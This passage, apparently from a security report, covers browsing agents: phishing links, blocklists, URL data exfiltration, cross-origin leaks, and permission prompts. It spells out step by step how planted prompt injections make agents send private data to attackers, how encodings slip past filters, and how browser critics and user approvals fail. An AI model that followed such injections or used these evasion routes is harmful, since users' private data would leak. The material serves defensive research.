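1Password, which makes a password manager, then gave the models 1,200 words of security advice, including a rule to read the domain from right to left before opening a link. With this advice, every model scored 100 per cent on this task. Meller credits that rule, but the models received all the advice at once, so the rule's own contribution is unknown.

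Reading from right to left helps less with `dyson-official-clearance.shop`, the address of a fake vacuum cleaner shop in another task, because the brand name is part of the registered domain. The agent also has to know that Dyson sells from `dyson.com`. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the fake shop the user's card details. An agent given the advice recognised that the domain wasn't Dyson's. Meller gives no results for harmless links, so the advice may have made the agents reject honest shops with unfamiliar addresses too.

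More recent models may make little use of addresses. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the address from three of these models, which still detected scam sites at almost the same rate.

### Blocklists and reputation services

With a blocklist, the agent checks a link against addresses already found to be harmful instead of relying on the model's guess. The operator collects suspicious addresses, checks them and adds the confirmed ones to the list. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google Safe Browsing, one of the most widely used blocklists, to warn their users. Reputation services score a domain on evidence such as its age and past complaints. An index of known public addresses helps stop the agent from leaking private data in a link.

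The main weakness of blocklists is that they miss many phishing sites. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and revisited live sites every 30 minutes. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers. Safe Browsing flagged only 18.4 per cent of the addresses.

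Safe Browsing took an average of 4.5 days to detect a phishing site, but a minority of very slow cases raised that figure, and the median was 5.8 hours. Half of the sites went offline within about 5.5 hours, and 84 per cent of Safe Browsing's detections came after the site had gone down.

Lee and colleagues collected the list through an interface meant for keeping a local copy, so their results may understate what Chrome catches now. According to KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, Chrome used to refresh its local copy every 30 to 60 minutes, and Google has since added live checks against its server. Google expected the live checks to block 25 per cent more phishing attempts. The same gain would raise the coverage Lee and colleagues measured to only about 23 per cent.

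A browsing agent may not get even this protection. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) compared eight agents with the ordinary browsers underneath them. They explain that developers who modify a browser can accidentally disable its safety features. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* reports that six of the eight agents showed no warning for sites on Safe Browsing lists. A harness can avoid this by checking the lists itself before each visit.

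The agent has a strong reason to avoid an address on the list, but an unlisted address is only slightly safer than average. If one page in a thousand is hostile and the list includes 18.4 per cent of hostile pages, an unlisted page still has about a 0.0008 chance of being hostile, which is twice the signed-in agent's threshold for opening a page without asking.

### Where a domain's reputation misleads

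Hacked sites are hard to catch because their domains had built a good reputation before the break-in. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that blocklists listed hacked domains a median of 86 days after registration, compared with 16.3 days for domains that attackers had registered themselves. The 86 days include time before the break-in, so users weren't necessarily in danger throughout. Age is also a poor test for the attackers' own domains. Half of them were more than 16 days old when they were blocklisted, so an agent that avoided only domains less than two weeks old could still open many of them.

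Attackers can also exploit a hosting company's reputation. Lee and colleagues analysed 90,356 phishing domains and found that about 45 per cent were on web-hosting services such as Wix. Blocking the whole service would cut off its legitimate customers. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) argues that the most efficient remedy is for the hosting company to remove the page. Blocking the server's numerical IP address can also cut off unrelated sites. Lee and colleagues found that 99.8 per cent of phishing-related IP addresses belonged to content delivery networks and similar services, which carry traffic for many sites.

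New domains have no reputation to check. Many are malicious, but estimates depend on the definition. *DarkDNS* (2024) cites an estimate by the internet company Akamai that 20.1 per cent of newly registered domains were malicious, and one of 70 per cent from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which also counted suspicious sites and those unsuitable for work. On Akamai's figure, an agent that rejected every new domain would be wrong about four times out of five, and might reject the only shop that sells what the user needs.

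Waiting for a new domain to develop a reputation doesn't solve the problem of how to judge it. DarkDNS cites a 2018 finding that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours.

A redirect can take an agent to a different address from the one it checked. Wu and colleagues document a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels. It led to a page that, after about a second, sent the browser to a fake ALDI shop on a different domain. Lee and colleagues found that Safe Browsing was 8.24 times less likely to flag phishing addresses that used redirects. One campaign aimed at Instagram users changed its redirect addresses nine times in 24 hours.

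A harness should check every new address before the browser loads it, including when an open page redirects the browser.

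## Links that carry private data out

Blocklists and phishing filters are designed to detect links to harmful pages. In URL exfiltration, the page can be blank, because the attacker only wants the request, whose URL contains the private data.

### From the agent's context to a server log

Suppose the agent shopping for a dishwasher pump has the owner's email address in its context, and one of the reviews it reads contains a prompt injection. The attacker controls the review and a server at `example.net`. The leak takes four steps:

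1. The model follows the injection and writes an address on `example.net` with the owner's email address in the parameters.
2. The harness requests that address.
3. The server records the full address in its log.
4. The server returns a blank page or an error, and the agent goes back to shopping.

The attacker can now read the email address in the log. The agent may still recommend the right pump at the right price, so the owner sees nothing wrong. Encrypting the request with `https` doesn't help, because the attacker's server is the one that decrypts it.

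An agent can leak private data through a link even if it has no tool for opening pages. If the model's answer includes the address of an image, many chat apps request the image automatically to display it. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram also automatically fetch a title and thumbnail for a link in a message. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* shows that these previews can leak data as soon as an agent replies, before the user clicks anything. OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, had this problem on Telegram with the default settings. Its users can switch previews off, and Willison (2024) notes that apps posting to Slack can do the same for their own messages.

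Requests that carry data out can come from different computers. The user's device usually loads an image, the messaging company's server fetches a preview, and the AI company's server may run the tool that opens pages. A filter in one place can therefore miss a leak from another. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that sent data out from OpenAI's cloud, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the leak.

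### How often agents leak

Lan and colleagues measured this kind of leak in their Silent Egress experiment. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and had a secret key in its context when the user asked it to summarise a page. The researchers put an injection in the page's title, description, body or link text to obtain the key, either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

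The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88 per cent) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. Asking for the whole key worked in 238 of 240 runs, and asking for it in pieces worked in 185 of 240. Redirects made almost no difference. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer alone would have missed them.

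The 88 per cent includes every run in which a request reached the attacker's server, whether or not it contained the key. When the attacker asked for the whole key, the first request contained sensitive data in about 97 per cent of runs. The split-key results are harder to interpret because Lan and colleagues report sensitive data in the first request in 26 per cent of runs but in the first three requests in only 16 per cent, and by their own definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

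They then tested defences on one combination in which the attack had always worked, with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labelling web content as untrusted data | 100% |
| Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content | 67% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| Allow-list of four domains | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious-looking addresses | 0% |
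| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 0% |

The last three defences worked better because the harness enforces them whatever the model decides. However, the attacker's domain was clearly not on the allow-list, and one of the words that the filter for suspicious addresses looked for appeared in the attack's addresses. An adaptive attacker would change the wording.

Filters that look for the secret itself are also easy to evade. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) had GPT-4o disguise a secret with simple encodings before sending it out. A filter that searched for the exact secret reduced the leak rate only from 56.7 to 50 per cent. A better filter undid the encodings that the researchers had anticipated. It stopped all the leaks that used those encodings, but missed every leak that used one they had held back.

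### What one small model can show

Silent Egress shows that an agent can leak data without any sign of it in the answer. It doesn't show how often other agents would leak, because Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the key in the context and giving the model only minimal instructions.

Rahman and Kim tested the same model with an instruction to keep a secret. It leaked the secret in 10 per cent of trials when the attacks were openly worded, and in 62.5 per cent when they presented the secret as a routine technical detail. For GPT-4o, the rates were 0 and 40 per cent. The instruction probably doesn't explain much of the difference from the results in Silent Egress, since removing it had little effect on GPT-4o.

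The wording mattered so much that even these rates are poor estimates of the risk. Five versions of one attack on GPT-4o had success rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding one that worked.

ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 trials with similar attacks. The true leak rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the product had stopped the leaks. They also looked for the secret in ChatGPT's reply, so the trials provide little evidence about leaks through web requests.

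A broader test found large differences between models. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tried to use hidden text on a page to make agents look up a company secret and send it out in a web request, with 1,068 attempts on each model. The success rate was 72.4 per cent for Grok 4 and zero for several others, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Success rates were not clearly related to model size.

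Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models could be easier to exploit because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. These results give that idea little support, although model size is only a rough measure of capability. The zeros don't prove that the models that resisted are safe, because Rall and colleagues tried each variant once and didn't adapt their attacks to those models.

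The 88 per cent figure therefore applies to one model in one set-up. The advantage of harness controls is more likely to carry over to other agents, because those controls don't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

### Partial fixes in ChatGPT, 2023–2025

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, told OpenAI in April 2023 that a prompt injection could make ChatGPT leak data by displaying an image. Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed that May by restricting where the browser could load images from.

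OpenAI's first fix came in December 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, ChatGPT's web app began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before loading it. The iPhone app didn't have the check yet. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, each standing for a letter or digit, and nine passed the check, so small amounts of data could still get out.

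The check also accepted some domains that attackers could use. One was `windows.net`, where anyone can rent storage from Microsoft and read the logs of requests to it. Rehberger reported this in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how he used it in 2025 to extract a user's chat history. The security firm Tenable had independently reported a way around the check in December 2024, according to its *TRA-2025-06* (2025). Around August 2025, OpenAI blocked the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated.

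After ShadowLeak, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address. Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware found a way around this rule. His attack, ZombieAgent, gave ChatGPT a fixed set of addresses and leaked data through which ones ChatGPT opened. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, according to CCStartup's *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat.

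### Opening only public addresses

In January 2026, OpenAI explained how it uses a public index to protect ChatGPT and its agents:

1. A crawler records public addresses as it scans the web, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the harness looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
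3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the harness either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can still choose to open it.

The crawler can record `shop.example.com/pumps/drain?model=D40` because that page is public. It is very unlikely to have recorded the same URL with the owner's email address added to the end, because that URL probably didn't exist until the model wrote it. The harness doesn't have to detect the email address, so disguising it doesn't help the attacker.

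OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found two problems. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's. For example, Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a redirect on Anthropic's `claude.com` that would forward visitors to any site. A strict list would also block much of the web and produce too many warnings.

A third problem is that attackers can often receive data on a trusted domain, as they could with `windows.net`. Willison has collected other examples. The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could collect emails in a form. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could reach Anthropic's own developer service, where an attacker's account could receive the user's files. Salesforce had left an expired domain on its trusted list, and security researchers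 registered it.

Requiring an exact match makes redirects much less useful for stealing data, because the first server can pass on only the information it has, and a public address reveals nothing private about the user. In a signed-in browser, though, cookies might let the server identify the user.

Google has a similar rule. Parker explains that Chrome's agent can open an address written by the model only if it is a known public address and passes Chrome's other navigation checks.

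OpenAI's check is only meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it loads. It doesn't ensure that the page is truthful, stop a prompt injection on it, or cover data that the agent types into a form.

### What the choice of address reveals

Even if every address is public, the agent's choice among them can reveal private data. Suppose an attacker has N pages in the index and can influence which one the agent opens. Each request then gives the attacker at most log₂ N bits, ignoring what the timing reveals. Two pages give one bit, enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as whether the owner has an account at a particular bank. With 36 pages, each request can give just over 5 bits, enough for one letter or digit.

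If an agent can choose among N pages for each request, k requests can leak at most k × log₂ N bits. Doubling the number of pages adds only one bit per request, so repeated requests matter more. Sixteen random digits, about the length of a card number, contain roughly 53 bits. Leaking them would take at least 11 requests with 36 pages to choose from, or 6 with 1,024.

In 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul demonstrated this kind of leak against Claude. Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses still let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul built a site where the links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. Checking links against a public index would also have blocked Paul's, unless the crawler had already recorded them.

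In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls OpenAI's defence a significant improvement but says it doesn't solve the problem. Anyone with a large website probably has enough indexed pages to leak small amounts of data, and OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper.

He proposes two further limits. The harness could save a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that reopening the page wouldn't send a new request. It could also stop an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

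With 36 pages, allowing one visit to each would cap the leak at about 140 bits per session if the attacker could see the order of the requests, or 36 bits if the attacker could see only which pages the agent had opened. Rehberger notes that requests can arrive out of order, so the attacker may not always get the larger amount. But an attacker with thousands of indexed pages wouldn't need repeat visits, so limiting them would do little.

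Limiting the total number of requests would help even against an attacker with many pages. In 2023, Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT display only one image, or at most a handful, in each response. Lan and colleagues recommend limiting requests per session and monitoring several requests together. A tight limit would hinder an agent comparing fifty pumps, and an attacker with several websites could get around a per-site limit.

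Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the check or use it. Similarly, PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers could leak data by displaying images, even when a developer had blocked images in the app itself.

### Harmless links that fail the check

Many ordinary addresses won't be in a public index:

- A shop may have listed the pump this morning, before the crawler visited.
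- The page for tracking the owner's order may have an address that only the owner has received.
- A search on the shop's website may create a new address containing the search terms.

Some of these addresses contain private information. A search address can include whatever the agent typed, and anyone with the link to an order page may be able to open it. The check can't distinguish these addresses from the address of the new pump listing, which contains nothing private.

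OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless links fail its check. These failures matter most when a user wants a pump that only one shop stocks and the shop's page is new, because the user then has to decide whether to open the link. OpenAI's warning shows the link's address, so the user may notice an email address in it. An email address disguised as a long string of letters and numbers would be much harder to spot, because many harmless links also contain such strings.

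An agent that clicks through a website may avoid some of these false alarms. Parker says Chrome's check applies to addresses that the model writes. When an agent uses a shop's search box, the browser normally creates the address from the form, so the check may not apply. The shop still receives everything the agent typed.

People who handle very sensitive data can choose a stricter setting, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, and Willison (2026) notes that the company was making it available to personal accounts by June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside the company's controlled network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. An attacker therefore can't learn anything from which page the agent chooses to read.

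OpenAI's Lockdown Mode setting limits the user much more than an occasional warning does. According to the help page *Lockdown Mode*, it turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and search results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT could still help the owner identify the right pump, but it couldn't check today's price or place the order. A prompt injection in a saved page could still make the answer wrong. Data may also leak through connected apps, and the setting doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

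## Limiting the sites an agent can reach and use

Address checks control only what an agent puts in a URL. An agent can also read the owner's email in one tab and type what it finds into a form in another, or use the owner's bank session to make a payment. Browser makers and researchers are trying to prevent this by limiting which sites an agent can use for a task, what it can do there and which accounts it can reach.

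### How data crosses between sites

To test seven browsers in early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner built pages that each stated a different fact about a fictional Alice, such as that she likes cats. Some pages contained a frame, a second page displayed inside the first. If an agent's summary mentioned an animal named only in the frame, the agent had read both pages.

| Agent | Read frames from other origins | Typed into pages when asked | Data theft between origins |
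|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Preconditions only |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Preconditions only |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Preconditions only |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after permission to switch modes | Not shown |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | Not shown |

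To attack Atlas, the researchers made a page that contained a frame from another origin and a simplified prompt injection. When the user asked for a summary, the agent typed one that included the frame's contents into a form on the page, and the form automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking text from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because browsers and websites usually keep private data out of frames on other people's sites, but many sites with private data display advertisements in frames.

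Chrome, Claude and Comet could also read across origins and type into pages, but they did not follow the simple injection tried by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who weren't trying to develop a better one. Claude for Chrome would be especially dangerous if an injection succeeded, because it could run its own scripts on any page. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read a password displayed as dots. The tests used permissive settings, with Atlas signed in to the user's accounts and Claude set to act without asking.

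A hostile page can also affect later tasks without injection. Several agents carried facts from earlier pages into new conversations. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that an agent might recognise a bank site as fake while visiting it, but later give the user the phone number it read there.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox hadn't replied by the time the paper came out. The researchers recommended that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but later advised proceeding with caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

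Wang and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that OpenAI had found missing. They had agents work first on an imitation private page, such as a bank account or inbox, and then on an imitation public site, such as Reddit or Google Forms, where they had planted an injection. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs for Atlas, and 92 in 150 for Comet running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

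Without the injection, agents that visited the two pages one after the other leaked nothing. But in the earlier example with no attacker, BrowserOS leaked the private frame's data every time it summarised the page containing the frame. It was the only browser tested in that example.

### Chrome's limits on a shopping task

Google launched Chrome's agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Parker had described its security design the month before. For the owner who wants a dishwasher pump, the full design would work roughly like this:

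1. The planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, proposes visiting a repair forum and a parts shop. A separate gating function decides whether those origins are relevant to the task. It sees no untrusted page content, so a planted review can't influence it directly.
2. The gating function marks the forum as read-only and the shop as readable and writable. The agent can read both sites but can click and type only in the shop.
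3. The shop's page includes an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin. Chrome leaves the frame out of what the planner sees.
4. The planner proposes adding a pump to the cart. Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether this serves the user's goal. The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action, without the page's text.
5. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries something else. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user.
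6. At the payment page, the agent stops for the owner.

A version of the critic also checks every move to a new origin, including when an open page redirects the browser on its own. If the planner followed an injected instruction to open the owner's bank site, that move would still have to pass the critic's check.

The two lists also limit where data can go, because the agent can write only to sites on the second list. Suppose the owner has 20 sites open. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any other, which makes 380 possible routes (20 × 19). If the task needs six sites and the agent can write to only two of them, there are 10 possible routes (2 × 5).

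Chrome first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-and-write list. If all six sites went on that list, there would be 30 routes. The missing read-only list may explain why Chrome could read frames from other origins in the Washington tests, which ran around the time of the launch.

By August 2026, Google was still describing the same main defences. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, runs the critic and requires human approval for actions such as payments and mass emails. Chrome's history now also labels pages the agent opened in the background, so the owner can see where it went. Berschadski doesn't mention a separate read-only list, so it's unclear whether Google has added one.

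### Where the critic and the lists fall short

A critic that receives little information about the page can block useful actions that seem unrelated to the user's request. Suppose the planner finds on the repair forum that the manufacturer has replaced the D40's pump with a part sold for the D52. The planner should now search for the D52 part. The critic receives a request for a D40 pump and an action about a different dishwasher, so it may veto the search. Parker gives no figures for how often this happens, but says that Google will adjust the checks to reduce unnecessary friction.

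The critic can also approve harmful actions that look relevant. If a planted review leads the planner to choose a pump that doesn't fit, the critic may approve adding it to the cart because the owner asked for a dishwasher pump. The origin lists don't prevent this, because the review is on the shop's own site. The critic is more likely to stop the agent from following an injected instruction to post the owner's address in a review, since writing reviews isn't part of the task.

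Anthropic gives its automatic check on each action more context by letting it see the latest screenshot, according to *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. The screenshot should help the checker recognise a sensible detour, but it also exposes the checker to whatever an attacker has put on the page. Neither company has published a comparison showing which choice works better.

Relevance is similarly hard for the gating function to determine. The owner's email may contain the receipt with the dishwasher's model number, so reading it could help with the task, but it could also be the first step in a leak. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google doesn't explain how Chrome determines which origins are relevant or how well this works against malicious input.

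### Rules for actions and data

Permission to use an origin covers many different actions. On one shop's site, an agent might search for a pump, order it, change the delivery address or delete the account. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, propose separate rules for these actions.

Writing such rules for mouse clicks is impractical, because a click at the same point on the screen might read an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking a single tool doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

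The request that a click sends to the server is more informative. On GitLab, a service for storing code, a particular kind of request to a particular address always adds a new access key to the account. ceLLMate uses this in four steps:

1. The website's developers publish a list of the requests an agent might send and what each one does.
2. The developers or another trusted party write rules, such as "allow a purchase if the total is no more than a set amount".
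3. A language model reads the user's request, without any web pages, and picks the fewest rules that the task needs. The user reviews them.
4. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the rules don't allow.

Across shopping, travel and coding tasks, the three models tested chose the right rules at least 94 per cent of the time. Filling in details, such as a spending limit, was harder. In 32 shopping tasks that also required this, the models got everything right 81 to 97 per cent of the time.

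To test the blocking, the researchers wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent and attempted 12 attacks on GitLab. The extension blocked all 12. Every attack required an action the rules prohibited, so the test confirms that the extension enforces its rules but doesn't show how many real attacks the rules would cover. If a task allowed comments, an attacker could still get the agent to post a secret in one.

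ceLLMate added little delay. A sequence of 11 page loads took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, an increase of 7.25 to 15 per cent. The delay grew with the length of the site's list of requests.

ceLLMate would not suit the pump errand, though. It rejects requests that don't name a website, so the owner would have to choose a shop before the agent could look for one. It also depends on websites to publish their lists and keep them up to date. Meng and colleagues wrote the one for GitLab by hand, with 51 entries. A large shop might do this to protect its customers, but the only seller of a discontinued pump probably won't.

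A hijacked agent can also exploit small gaps in a rule. If the rule allows purchases under $50, the agent could place two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders.

Wang and colleagues' defence, SOPGuard, tracks where data came from. When the agent reads a page, the harness labels the text with the page's origin. If the agent summarises that text or combines it with something else, the model works out which labels the new text should inherit. Before the agent types anything into a page, the harness compares the labels on that text with the page's origin. If any label differs, the harness checks with the user first.

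Labelling every piece of text with the labels of every page visited would be simpler, but then nearly everything the agent typed would trigger a question. The two stronger models tested, GPT-5.4 and o3, assigned labels that closely matched those people chose. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary attacks. SOPGuard made each task take 2 to 6 per cent longer and had no detectable effect on how many the agent completed.

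In the main tests, SOPGuard reduced unauthorised leaks to zero. But a transfer no longer counts as unauthorised once the user approves it, so this result doesn't show whether users would approve transfers they shouldn't. SOPGuard would also sometimes ask for approval during ordinary work. If the agent finds the pump's part number on the manufacturer's site and types it into a shop's search box, SOPGuard asks the user for approval because the two sites have different origins.

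### Taking away accounts and tools

Isolation limits the damage without requiring anyone to decide whether each action is safe. The price is that the agent can do fewer tasks.

| Arrangement | Losses it prevents | Tasks it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out session | Misuse of the owner's accounts and the private pages behind them | Ordering through a saved account, tracking a delivery, reading email |
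| Separate browser profile with one account | Misuse of every other account | Combining private data from several accounts |
| Remote browser without the owner's logins | Access to the owner's sessions and local files | Using sites where the owner is already signed in, or devices on the home network |
| Quarantined model that reads pages but can't act | Most direct control of the agent's actions by page text | Following directions that the agent discovers on a page |

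A separate profile can be a good compromise for shopping. Suppose it holds only one shop account, with a prepaid card containing $60. The agent can still order the pump, but the owner can lose at most about $60 instead of $500. The agent can then open a page without asking if the chance that the page is harmful is below about 0.003, up from 0.0004.

Isolation of this kind tends to weaken with use. *The Verifiable Action Card* points out that real agents often have persistent profiles that keep logins between sessions. An owner who signs in to email for one task may leave the agent with access for months. Atlas's logged-in setting also stays on until the user changes it. A remote browser has the same weakness if the owner signs in to the bank there. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that strict sandboxes also take work to maintain, since each new capability needs configuring.

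The quarantined model comes from Willison's dual-model pattern, in which one model takes the user's request and controls the tools but never reads untrusted text. The second, quarantined model reads the pages and has no tools. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, builds on this pattern. It uses the trusted request to work out which steps the agent will take and where data may go, then enforces both in software.

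For the pump, the first model might write a plan before the agent opens any listing: search for pumps that fit the D40, collect each one's price and part number, choose the cheapest match under $60 and put it in the cart. The second model fills in the prices and part numbers. If a review contains an instruction to open the owner's email, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan has no step for reading email.

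A hostile page can still supply a false price, and the agent following the plan will then select the wrong pump. Attackers can also use branch steering, manipulating a page so that the agent takes a permitted but unintended branch of its plan. Meng and colleagues explain that a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a computer remains vulnerable to this attack.

They also argue that CaMeL is poorly suited to browsers. Its protection depends on tools with clear meanings, such as "send email", while a browsing agent mostly clicks and types. A plan written in advance also can't easily adapt when the agent learns from the forum that the D40 now takes a D52 pump.

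Parker says these ideas partly inspired Chrome's critic, but Chrome isolates only the critic and the gating function. Its planner still reads web pages, which lets it adapt to what it finds but leaves it open to injections.

### When the browser asks the user

Most of these systems hand difficult cases to a person. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide which banking and medical sites require asking the user, and a mix of fixed and model-based checks to recognise a purchase. Its planner has no direct access to saved passwords.

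Claude in Chrome, the successor to the version in the Washington study, has three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*: it can ask before each action, check actions automatically or skip approval. In the first setting, the user can allow one action or every action on a site. Even with permission for the whole site, Claude asks before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting authorisations. Companies can also restrict it to an allow-list of sites.

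Permission for a whole site saves the owner many questions, but it also covers actions prompted by a planted review. Anthropic therefore forbids Claude from taking some actions in every setting, including permanent deletions and purchases, so the owner has to pay for the pump that Claude finds.

Anthropic has also moved away from asking users to approve each step. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that compares each action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

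### How carefully people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

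An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent. The experiment supports a product change Anthropic was making, and the testers worked in a practice environment, so people might take more care when their own money is at risk. Still, the drop over a session is what one would expect if people approve out of habit.

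In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied tasks closer to ordinary browsing. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

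| How the agent got permission | Average number of questions | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 46% |
| Participants set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Participants in the third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them, but the study didn't test this explanation. The groups were also asked about different actions, because an action set to "never" didn't produce a question.

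Some approvals may have been deliberate. When the agent asked about every action, 88 per cent of participants let it call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 per cent let it announce their trip publicly. Yan counted both as overreach because neither was part of the task. The results therefore don't measure how often users would approve an attack.

Cutting the questions from 18 to 10 didn't make participants noticeably more careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts.

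The two experiments lead to different decisions about the pump. In the earlier figures, one page in a thousand is harmful, the possible loss is $500 and asking the owner costs 20 cents. Opening the page without asking is worth about 50 cents on average. Asking is worth about 60 cents if the owner approves 40 per cent of harmful pages. If the owner misses 86 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, asking is worth only about 37 cents, which is less than opening the page without asking.

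People approved prompts out of habit before AI agents existed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 on security indicators, browser phishing warnings and Windows permission prompts. They conclude from these studies that people don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that repeated prompts cause fatigue and less secure behaviour.

Software practitioners describe something similar with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Some people eventually turn off the approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them, users had approved all actions in advance.

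### Questions that help the user decide

Of the 290 reports of damaged files, 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the action would do. A user who sees a technical command may not know that it will delete a folder. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise criticizes prompts that ask "Allow this action?" without context, which leave people essentially guessing.

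Asking users to approve a whole plan may work better. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, so they don't measure how well people spot danger, but they do suggest that people read plans before answering. In its older side panel, Claude in Chrome shows a plan listing the websites it intends to use, and it needs new permission to use others. The pump's owner could notice an unexpected email account on that list before the agent opens it.

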